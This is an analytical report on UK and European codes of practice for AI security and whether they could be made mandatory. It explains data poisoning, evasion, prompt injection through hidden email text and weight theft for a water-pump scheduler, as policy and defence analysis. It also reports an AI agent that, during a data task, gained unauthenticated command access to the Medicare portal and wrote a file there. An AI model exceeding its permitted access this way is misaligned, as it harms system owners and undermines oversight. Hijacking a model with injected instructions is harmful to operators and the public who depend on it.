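# Mandatory codes of practice for AI security: how strict they can be and whether developers can follow them

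## AI security and the codes written for it

AI security is the protection of an AI system, the data it learns from and the model inside it against deliberate attack. It is a branch of cyber security, but it has become its own subject because systems that learn from data have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Since 2023 several governments have published codes of practice that set out security measures for the organisations that build or run AI systems. Most of these codes are voluntary. The British code has spread furthest and is now the basis of a European standard. Whether governments should make the codes compulsory, at least where a failure could cut off water or power or cripple a military system, depends a good deal on what they contain.

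AI security deals with deliberate attempts to corrupt, fool or steal an AI system. Suppose a water company uses such a system to schedule its pumps. An attack on the scheduler is a matter of AI security. If criminals use a chatbot to write convincing emails to the company's staff and so get into its billing records, they have attacked the company with AI, but the scheduler is not involved. If the company has a heatwave unlike any in its records, the scheduler may forecast too little demand and let a reservoir run dry, which is an accident. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, published in May 2024, draws the same boundary. It covers risks to AI and leaves out both safety and the cyber risks that stem from AI. The boundary is harder to see in practice, because staff who notice the forecasts going wrong may not know for some time whether someone has tampered with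 the data or people have changed their habits.

### Four attacks on a pump scheduler

The water company's system has two parts. A forecasting model learns from years of meter readings and weather records, predicts the next day's demand and sets the pumps to fill the reservoirs while electricity is cheap. A language model reads maintenance reports and contractors' emails and takes pumps that need repair out of the schedule.

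In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. Someone with access to the archive of meter readings could add false ones, so that the forecasting model learns to expect low demand on the evenings when demand is highest, and nobody would notice until the reservoirs ran low. Developers who train on public data have little control over who has altered it, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) expects them to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

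In an evasion attack, the attacker gives the finished model an input designed to fool it, without altering the training data. For example, an attacker could slightly change a few live pressure readings, keeping each within its normal range, so that the forecast comes out far too low. The Code's glossary has no entry for evasion. The nearest term is "adversarial attack", which covers any specially crafted input that makes a model err.

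Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A contractor's email to a water company might contain a line of white text on a white background saying to mark pumps 3 and 4 as broken. No human sees it, but the language model may act on it, because it has no built-in way to tell data from instructions. As an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put it, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'". The damage depends on what the model can do, which at the water company could include controlling the pumps. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

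The fourth attack is theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the forecasting model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can test evasion attacks on it in private until one works. Even without breaking in, an attacker who can send a model enough queries through its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs use it, may be able to reconstruct much of it from the answers.

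### What the UK Code contains

The UK government published its Code on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles are grouped into five phases of a system's life and contain 72 numbered provisions. The table gives a shortened version of one provision for each principle.

| Phase | Principle | One of its provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Organisations' security training shall include AI security |
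| | 2. Design the system for security as well as functionality and performance | Developers and operators shall give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | Developers shall tell operators about threats they cannot resolve |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers and operators should build in the means for human oversight |
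| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers who offer an API shall apply controls against attacks through it |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers shall release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) so that others can check that model components are authentic |
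| | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Developers and operators should use independent security testers |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Operators shall tell end-users about security-relevant updates |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations | Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
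| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Operators shall log system and user actions |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers and operators who retire a system shall securely delete its data and configuration details |

The Code assigns duties by role, and one organisation can hold several roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys one in its own infrastructure. Data custodians control permissions for the data and maintain its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, while affected entities are people and technologies that it affects only indirectly. If the water company buys its scheduler from a software firm, the firm is the developer, and the company is the operator and probably a data custodian, since it controls the meter readings. Its control-room staff are end-users, and the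 households on its network are affected entities. If the company's own engineers adapt an openly available model instead, the company takes on a developer's duties too. Vendors that only resell models and academics whose systems never go into service will probably fall outside the Code.

The Code follows standards bodies in using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. It uses "may" for something that is possible, where the 2024 draft used "can" and "could". "Shall" is also the strongest word available to drafters at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which later took up the Code, because ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in quotations. The Code is voluntary, so even a "shall" applies only to those who choose to follow it, though the government expects them to meet every "shall" at least. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and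 the other 23 contain only recommendations. The recommendations are most concentrated in the principles on human oversight, testing and monitoring, with some odd results. For example, an operator is required to log what its system and its users do but is only advised to analyse the logs, which is how anyone would find signs of an attack.

The code covers the four attacks unevenly. To counter poisoning, developers shall record where public training data came from, and they share a duty with operators and data custodians to check and sanitise data. A very broad provision covers evasion by requiring developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights could be confidential, and those who offer an API shall apply controls such as a limit on the rate of queries, which makes a model harder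 to reconstruct. The introduction gives prompt injection as one of the reasons for having a code, but no numbered provision names it. The most useful protection against it comes indirectly, from the rule on permissions. A water company that followed this rule would not let its email-reading model control any pump that the model did not need to control.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a draft code

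Much of this text comes from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in November 2023. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines are advice, written in the second person ("You know where your assets reside"). They cover four areas of the life cycle and have no numbered requirements.

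The NCSC placed responsibility for security risks on the providers of AI components, a decision that matters a great deal for any later rule. It reasoned that users, including companies that build other firms' AI components into their own products, rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell those further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely. The Code keeps this idea in the duty on developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve.

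The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned the guidelines into a draft code of 12 principles and put it out for comment in May 2024, along with research it had commissioned. IFF Research surveyed 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI companies, 39% said no and 33% did not know. These figures suggest that customers were putting little pressure on developers, which is an argument for some kind of intervention. There was less evidence of actual harm. A separate risk assessment gathered 22 examples of attacks on AI systems, but only a few had happened in real life, and the rest were proofs of concept.

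### The 2024 consultation

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. According to the NCSC's slides on the project, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the respondents included five governments, ten industry or trade associations and nine membership bodies, and 12 workshops were held alongside the consultation. Of the 72 respondents who gave their headquarters' location, 54% were based in the UK and 26% in North America. The results appear in the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025).

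The main question was whether respondents agreed with a plan to introduce a voluntary code and then develop a global standard based on it. Of the 116 who answered, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Some of those who disagreed saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory at once. Fewer thought the requirements should become mandatory at some point in the future. The government gave no count for any of these groups, but 11% of 116 is only about 13 respondents. The department also asked about the alternatives it had rejected, including regulation. Of the 98 who answered, 64% accepted its analysis, 20% did not and 15% were unsure. Those who disagreed often supported making the requirements mandatory. Respondents also expressed this view, less often, in the open question at the end.

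The 80% figure does not show that respondents opposed a mandatory code, because the main question did not ask them to choose between a voluntary code and a mandatory one. Someone who wanted a voluntary code now and a law in three years could consistently answer yes.

Opinion was more divided on whether the draft had enough detail to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% thought it did, 32% thought it did not and 23% did not know. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. All 48 respondents who thought the draft had enough detail added comments, and they most often asked for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance on how to implement the Code.

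Support for individual principles ranged from 83% for securing the supply chain to 90% for staff awareness, although a few respondents found some of them too burdensome. Half of the 100 who answered a question about gaps wanted further provisions. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, and the department rejected those as outside the Code's scope. The department also asked organisations whether the baseline requirements would affect them, financially or otherwise. Of the 65 that replied, 62% expected some effect, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. The department had asked for data but received very little, so the consultation gives no usable estimate of the cost of following the Code.

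### Why the Code stayed voluntary, and what changed in it

In the 2024 document, the UK government gave two reasons against regulation. It wanted to understand the evidence more fully first, and it wanted international agreement on baseline requirements before any country wrote them into law. It foresaw binding measures only for the most powerful AI systems, as a separate project. After the consultation, it added the scale of support for its plan as a third reason and said its priority "for now" was to publicise the Code and build the global standard.

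The appeal to public support is the weakest of these reasons, given what the question asked. The point about evidence was fair in 2024, when the department's own assessment had found so few real incidents. The wish for international agreement was reasonable, but it was only ever a reason for delay, and ETSI partly met it by adopting a European standard in December 2025. The department left itself room to change course by promising to monitor uptake of the Code and its effects, and to keep regulation under consideration.

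The department responded to the demand for more detail with a separate implementation guide rather than more sub-provisions, because it did not want to make the Code prescriptive. It also cited the 45% support for the existing level of detail. The software company Kainos wrote the guide, with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. The department still added several sub-provisions to the final Code, including the one on model weights.

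Other edits tightened some provisions and loosened others. The draft set a six-month interval for reviewing training material, which became "regularly". It also recommended that evaluations involve red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The department scaled back its testing provisions after some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. The provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state was weakened from "shall" to "should", which would matter to a water company recovering from an attack.

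The most telling change concerns public training data. The draft required developers and those in control of the data to validate that it would not compromise their security. The final Code requires developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. This weakens the duty from achieving a result to keeping a record, which may be sensible if developers cannot reliably find poisoned data beforehand.

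The department tightened other parts of the text. The code now requires operators to apply controls to the risks they identify, which the draft only recommended. Releasing cryptographic hashes also became a requirement. So did logging, but the requirement is narrower than the draft's recommendation that operators log all inputs and outputs. The department also added a thirteenth principle, on disposal.

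### The ETSI documents

ETSI is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. The UK government took its Code there because industry has a key role in ETSI's work, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. By April 2025, three months after the Code appeared, its content had become a 15-page technical specification, TS 104 223 (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). The implementation guide became a technical report, TR 104 128, which works through particular cases. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) names several of them, including customer-service and hospital chatbots, a fraud detection system and a law firm's research tool, but no industrial control system like the pump scheduler.

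The next step was to raise the specification to a full European Standard, which requires a formal vote. Hall, writing from inside the British department, explained in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution, gather comments on the text and then vote. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, keeping the five phases and the 13 principles. It gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

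Some of the supporting documents were still unfinished in January 2026. To show that it meets the standard, a company needs an agreed method of checking, which ETSI plans to provide in another specification, TS 104 216, on conformity assessment. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, published that month by the British technology trade association techUK, described the specification as still in development. ETSI (2026) also announced a further report that month, TR 104 159, which will apply the principles to generative AI. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, most of which are harms done with AI and so fall outside AI security as the Code uses the term.

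The UK government promised to update its Code to mirror the ETSI standard derived from it, and techUK expected the update "soon", but the government's official page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), lists no revision after 31 January 2025. ETSI presents its standard, EN 304 223, as a way to implement the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems, and has published a mapping between the two. However, adoption as a national standard does not by itself oblige any company to comply, and Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

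## Ways a code of practice can bind a company

A code binds a company only if a law or a contract gives it force, and people who call for a mandatory code can have different laws in mind. Some laws make it illegal to depart from the code, while others only make it harder for a company that has departed from it to defend itself later. The difference is clearest when a company skips one provision and uses another safeguard instead.

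Suppose the water company has adapted its own language model to read maintenance emails, which makes the company both developer and operator. The UK Code requires it to give the model only the permissions it needs on other systems. The engineers find it awkward to set permissions pump by pump, so they give the model access to every pump and have control-room staff approve each change before it takes effect. This might be about as safe as limiting the permissions, or much less safe if staff approve hundreds of changes a week and stop reading them. Nobody can be sure without testing it, so it matters a lot who has to prove whether the alternative is as safe.

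### Voluntary codes and purchase conditions

A company that departs from a voluntary code such as the UK's AI Code faces no penalty and does not have to explain why. If a customer sued a water company for negligence after a pump failure, the customer's lawyers could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but no statute sets how much weight the court must give it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) web page *Cyber security codes of practice* describes the Code and four others as possible "stepping stones" to international standards or domestic regulation.

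A government can give a code some force without legislating, by buying only from companies that follow it. If the water company supplied an army base under a contract that incorporated the Code, its broad permissions would be a breach of contract. To prove the breach, the buyer would only have to show that the company had not restricted them. The company could not use the approval step as a defence unless the contract allowed equivalent measures or the buyer agreed to the change. The buyer could then claim for any loss or, if the contract allowed it, terminate the contract. US defence contracts already impose cyber security rules in this way.

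Purchase conditions bind only those who sell to the government, so they do not cover most of a water company's business. The government can also easily threaten to impose them. Allnutt (2025), in *UK Government publishes cyber codes of practice*, reports that the government named procurement rules and legislation as stronger measures it could use if few organisations adopt another of its codes, on how company boards govern cyber risk.

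### Codes that courts and regulators must consider

British workplace safety law gives codes a stronger role. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can approve a code of practice as guidance on a legal duty after consulting and obtaining a minister's consent. Under section 17, failing to follow the code is not in itself grounds for a civil or criminal case. But if prosecutors charge a company with breaching the underlying duty and prove that it failed to follow a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat that part of the case as proved unless the company convinces the court that it met the duty in some other way.

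If an AI code had this status, and a law required the water company to secure its pump controls, the prosecutor would have to prove that the model had access to pumps it did not need. The company would then have to convince the court that the approval step gave the protection the law required. It would want to show test results and records of changes that staff had refused. A company that had never tested its substitute would probably lose, even if the substitute was good. The penalty would be the one for breaching the duty, which in health and safety law can be an unlimited fine.

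The telecoms security code has a weaker effect. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 placed security duties on the companies that run public networks, and regulations made in 2022 added specific requirements. A code of practice sits beneath these. Ministers must lay a draft of the code before Parliament, and either House can block it within 40 days. As in workplace safety, a departure from the code does not by itself make a company liable. Courts and Ofcom, the communications regulator, must take relevant provisions into account, but the Act does not require them to treat a breach as proved.

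However, if Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has departed from the code, it can direct the company to say whether it has and explain why. Under a similar AI code, the water company would have to tell its regulator why it had given the model such broad access and why it thought the approval step was enough. The regulator would still have to establish that the arrangement breached the company's security duty. If it did, the company could face measures similar to those in telecoms, where Ofcom can order a company to remedy a breach and fine it up to 10% of relevant turnover. Ofcom can also direct a company to take interim steps while the case continues.

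This flexibility lets the code include a lot of technical detail. DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, revised in July 2026, states that its measures are not the only way to comply, because what is appropriate and proportionate depends on the company. DSIT expects companies with a relevant turnover of £50 million or more to follow the measures, and gives those below £1 billion longer to adopt some of them. Companies below £50 million need not follow the code, although most still have the legal duties. The NCSC advises on the technical content but does not report companies to Ofcom or tell them whether they comply, presumably so that companies will speak to it openly.

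Both arrangements depend on a legal duty to which the code can attach. An AI code would need one too, and for British infrastructure the natural place to look for it is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Copying the AI Code's provisions into a statute would be risky because most of them use the word "shall". HSE warns in its guidance on proof that "shall" in a statute imposes an absolute duty, and that a defendant cannot argue that the task was difficult or even impossible. If the AI Code's provision on withstanding adversarial attacks, which uses the word, became an unqualified statutory duty, a company could commit an offence each time an attack succeeded, whatever precautions it had taken.

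### A standard that creates a presumption

The EU's AI Act rewards companies for following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so ETSI's adoption of EN 304 223 was not enough to create one.

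Suppose the water company operated in the EU, its model counted as high-risk, and a harmonised standard contained the rule on permissions. If the company followed the rule, a regulator who thought the permissions insecure would have to show why. If it relied on staff approval instead, it would lose the presumption on that point. That would not be an offence, but the company would have to show in its technical documentation that its safeguard met the Act's cyber security requirement. If the safeguard did not meet it, the company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

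The standard remains legally optional, but a small developer may have little choice in practice, because following a published standard costs much less than proving from first principles that another method works. A large developer with its own security researchers can afford to depart from the standard, and may sometimes have good reason to.

### Singapore's binding code

Singapore's Cybersecurity Code of Practice comes closest to what most people probably mean by a mandatory code. It applies to owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has designated as necessary for essential services. The governing provision, reproduced in LawPlayer's *§ 35A — Codes of practice and standards of performance*, makes compliance a legal duty for everyone to whom a code applies, even though the code has "no legislative effect". Because the code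 is not itself legislation, the Commissioner can amend it without going to Parliament, and the Act overrides any part of the code that conflicts with it.

If Singapore's code contained the rule on permissions, the Commissioner would only have to show that the water company had not followed it. The approval step would be no defence, however well it worked. To depart from the rule, the company would need a waiver, which the Commissioner can grant for any part of a code, with or without a time limit. The company would therefore have to make its case beforehand, whereas a British employer can wait until someone prosecutes.

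A company could not easily hide a breach of the code. The Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires an audit of compliance at least every two years, by an auditor the Commissioner has approved or appointed, and the company must submit the report within 30 days. The Commissioner can then direct the company to comply by a set date, normally after considering its objections. A company that ignores the direction without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Managers can be guilty of the same offence if they ought to have known about it and did not take all reasonable steps to stop it.

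The Act also allows the Commissioner to transfer an owner's duties to another party if the owner proves that it cannot change the system and that the other party can. This could suit a water company that relies entirely on a software firm to run and update its AI system.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) announced in July that a new version of the code, the first since 2022, would appear later in the year, along with a separate code for cloud services. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore cybersecurity code of practice to be updated* (2026), one of the agency's reasons is that attackers using the most advanced AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. That reason concerns attacks made with AI, so the update does not by itself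 make Singapore's code a model for protecting AI systems. Even a code that is easy to amend can change slowly. Singapore's went about four years without an update, and the British telecoms code went more than three and a half.

### How 13 guidelines became three legal requirements

The UK has already turned one voluntary security code into law. It first took the code through ETSI, as it later did with the AI Code. In March 2018 the government published a code for the consumer Internet of Things (IoT), meaning household devices that connect to the internet, such as doorbells, baby monitors and televisions. Its 13 guidelines described outcomes and left the methods to manufacturers. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, with 13 matching sets of requirements.

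The government meanwhile commissioned research on regulation, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024). In November 2021 ministers introduced the bill that became the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. The Act created duties and penalties but left the security requirements to regulations. Ministers made the regulations in September 2023, and they took effect on 29 April 2024, six years after the code first appeared.

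The regulations contain three security requirements:

- A device's password must not be easy to guess or part of a simple sequence, and each device must have a different one.
- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report one will receive an acknowledgement and updates.
- The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates.

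According to the government's guidance, the *Regulations* are based on the code's top three principles. A manufacturer that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues after the payment deadline.

The other ten guidelines remained voluntary. They include storing passwords and keys securely, encrypting communications, checking software for tampering, and validating the data a device receives. The three that became law lost much of their content, and only the password rule directly changes how a device works. Under the code, manufacturers were supposed to keep software updated and act on reported vulnerabilities in good time. The law requires them only to state how long they will provide updates, and to publish a contact for reports and a timetable for replies.

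ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* reports complaints that the Act did not go far enough. The consumer group Which? wanted it to set minimum support periods for different types of product and to cover online marketplaces.

Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, apart from the one on update periods. They had more trouble with other parts of the law. Some did not know whether it covered their Bluetooth devices, or what to write in the statement of compliance that must accompany each product. The law also applied to stock already in shops and warehouses, which manufacturers feared they might have to scrap.

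*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) set out conditions under which a product counts as compliant, similar to the EU's presumption of conformity. Later amendments, reproduced by vLex, added security labels from Japan and Singapore to these conditions.

### Compliance before and after the law

Before the law, shoppers could find out very little about a device's security. *Evidencing the cost of the UK government's proposed regulatory interventions* reports a market study that checked the online listings, packaging and manuals of 345 products. Depending on the product group, 0% to 6% gave information about security updates, and 0% to 8% about how to report a vulnerability. None gave information about default passwords. These figures measure what manufacturers disclosed, so a device could have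 had a good password system that its manufacturer didn't describe.

The best long-run data come from the security consultancy Copper Horse, which has counted vulnerability disclosure policies since 2018. Companies use these policies to tell outsiders how to report a security flaw and what the company will do about it. For *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2026), Panesar, Neve and colleagues checked the websites of 491 manufacturers of popular devices and found that 199 had a way to report flaws.

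| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share rose much faster after 2023, but this is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The 2023 figure was low partly because the researchers had greatly enlarged their sample that year. Measured from 2022, the share rose by about 4.5 percentage points a year, almost the same as in the four years before.

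The researchers' second measure fits UK law more closely because it counts only manufacturers that have a policy and say when they will respond, as the law requires. This share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some new policies name the UK Act or appear on a website's legal compliance page, so the law probably caused at least part of the rise. However, the 27.7% is not a UK compliance rate, because the sample is global and includes manufacturers that may not sell in Britain.

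In the months before the British law took effect, DSIT's researchers surveyed 33 manufacturers, and 19 said they already published a contact for all their products. The researchers had approached 394 companies, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, so the 33 probably complied better than average. A separate check of 70 companies' public information found evidence of a contact for only about a third. As the law took effect, the testing firm SafeShark examined 124 products, and 92 failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only 41% of the manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, though DSIT's survey had found 85% of manufacturers "very likely" to meet that requirement by then.

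Panesar and colleagues examined up to 15 popular manufacturers at each of six UK retailers. In 2025, 86% of the entries came from manufacturers with a disclosure policy, up from 73% a year earlier. The share was 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, but 60% at Amazon UK. But the American figure rose more, from 45% to 77%, without an equivalent law. Global manufacturers may have written a single policy to satisfy British law and published it everywhere, or the trend may have had little to do with Britain. The researchers also changed how many manufacturers they sampled at some shops, so comparisons between the years are less reliable.

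Some policies do not work in practice. Panesar and colleagues found that the web address for reporting flaws in Tefal's product manuals no longer worked. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the rules, could pursue such cases, but there is little public evidence of how often it does. Its list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for the security of connected devices.

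### What the narrowing implies for an AI code

If ministers treated the AI Code in the same way, they would probably choose provisions that an outsider can check quickly, such as publishing cryptographic hashes, documenting where public training data came from and telling users about security updates. None of these would stop the water company's model from following an instruction hidden in an email. The rule on permissions would do more, but an inspector enforcing it would have to examine the company's systems and judge what access the model needed.

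The reasons for choosing simple rules for household devices apply less well to infrastructure. Hundreds of manufacturers sell these devices, many from abroad, and DSIT's researchers struggled even to find the right person to talk to. A regulator in that position cannot review each company's engineering. A country has far fewer water and power companies, and their regulators already know them. The telecoms code shows that a government can give legal weight to a long, technical code when the regulator can ask for reasons and judge the answers. Singapore goes further and makes a whole code binding, but it relies on regular audits and a Commissioner who can waive provisions that do not fit.

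The more a code covers, therefore, the less strictly it can probably be enforced. A short list of requirements can carry automatic penalties because there is little to argue about. A code with 72 provisions, some of them vague, must let companies justify a different approach. The telecoms model looks like the better starting point for AI in infrastructure, provided the regulator employs people who can tell a good substitute from a bad one. Section 17 would put more pressure on companies, but it would also punish those that had a sound safeguard and could not prove it, which may be common with AI systems.

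Guidelines that stay voluntary also offer uncertain protection. None of the consumer-device counts covers the ten guidelines left out of the law, so they cannot show whether manufacturers also adopted those or stopped at the legal minimum. A government cannot rely on making the rest mandatory quickly, either. If a law based on the AI Code took as long as the one on household devices, it would come into force in early 2031.

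## The argument for compulsion and the objections to it

A law that might take six years is worth starting now only if companies would otherwise leave important AI systems poorly protected. The argument that they would, and that compulsion would help, has four premises:

1. An attack on an AI system in critical infrastructure or defence can do grave harm.
2. Companies spend too little on preventing such attacks, because other people bear much of the loss.
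3. Too few companies follow voluntary codes to make up the shortfall.
4. A compulsory code would improve security by enough to justify its cost.

Anyone who accepts all four points should want a compulsory code in these sectors. The argument relies mostly on the point about who bears the loss, which also has the best support. But the conclusion also requires that compulsion make AI systems more secure, and there is very little direct evidence that it does.

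### Premise 1: attacks on AI in these sectors can do grave harm

The most prominent recent warning is about attacks made with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. In November 2026 the NCSC said it was highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until it pays.) Such an attack could cripple a power company that had no AI of its own. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected a sharp rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

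The *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) does show that hostile states are willing to attack essential services. It describes an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. If it had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power. An attacker like that would presumably be just as willing to go through an AI system if that were the easiest way in.

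In several cases in 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, entered other organisations' systems. The best documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password and had created a small test file on it. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

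Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported in September that the portal's own code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no login. The documents released in November make an innocent explanation less likely, because the agency's security team had confirmed a vulnerability and OpenAI itself described the agent doing much more than reading an open page. Martin also reported findings by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, that agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on other websites in May and June, although their tasks were ordinary data retrieval.

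As far as anyone has shown, none of these agent cases was an attack on AI, such as poisoning training data or hiding instructions in what an agent reads. In the Medicare case, the AI agent was itself the intruder, and the weakness was in the portal it entered. The case therefore belongs to AI safety, although some measures in the AI Code, such as tight permissions and logs that somebody reads, might have limited the damage or revealed it sooner.

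The cases indirectly support the premise. If an agent can break into a server without being told to, an attacker who takes control of one through prompt injection could put the same abilities to worse use. The number of possible targets is also growing. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in autumn 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office. The figures do not measure how many of those businesses let AI control anything important.

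A sceptic can fairly object that this argument relies heavily on inference rather than on any actual disaster. The UK's 2024 risk assessment found mostly proofs of concept, and the real incidents in the NCSC's review came through familiar routes. For large organisations, 88% began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. If a water company has five security staff, working on data poisoning leaves them less time to fix the remote login that an attacker will probably use.

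One reply is that governments that wait for a serious attack on AI before they start to legislate will have no rules for years after it. Another is that much of the AI Code is ordinary security applied to a new kind of system, so following it need not take staff far from their other work. But the premise holds only where an AI system controls something important, so it supports regulating the pump scheduler but not the chatbot that answers questions about bills.

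### Premise 2: companies underinvest because others bear much of the loss

If an attack on the scheduler cuts off a city's water, the company pays for repairs and perhaps some compensation, while hospitals, factories and households bear the rest of the losses. A House of Lords committee warned in November 2026 that Britain was dangerously unprepared for crises that spread from one sector to others (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

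The standard way to think about how much a company will spend is a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. Let *L* be the loss from a breach and *S*(*z*) the probability of a breach when the company spends *z* on security. The company's expected cost is what it spends plus the loss it can still expect:

*z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*

Each extra pound reduces the risk by less than the pound before. The company should keep spending until one more pound reduces its expected loss by a pound, and accept the risk that remains. For the two broad families of risk curve that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

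The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the yearly probability of a successful attack on the scheduler is

*S*(*z*) = 0.2 / (1 + *z*/£100,000)

With no spending, the risk is 20%. The first £100,000 halves it to 10%, but the next £100,000 reduces it only to 6.7%. The best level of spending, *z*, satisfies (1 + *z*/£100,000)² = 0.2 × *L*/£100,000, where *L* is the potential loss. If the company stands to lose £10 million, the right-hand side is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and so the company spends about £347,000. If the loss to society as a whole, including the company, is £100 million, the same calculation gives about £1.31 million.

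| | Best for the company (loss of £10m) | Best for society (loss of £100m) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | £347,000 | £1.31m |
| Remaining risk of a breach | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Society's expected loss | £4.47m | £1.41m |
| Spending plus society's expected loss | £4.82m | £2.73m |

Raising spending from the level the company would choose to the level society would choose costs an extra £967,000 and cuts society's expected loss by about £3.06 million. The company would receive only £306,000 of that benefit, leaving it £661,000 worse off. Even a perfectly informed company would refuse to spend the extra money, so better guidance would not change its decision.

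This gap depends on how much of the loss falls on others. If society stood to lose £12 million instead of £100 million, the best amount to spend would be about £390,000, only £43,000 more than the company would choose anyway. An online shop might be in this position, and a compulsory code for online shops would probably cost more than it was worth.

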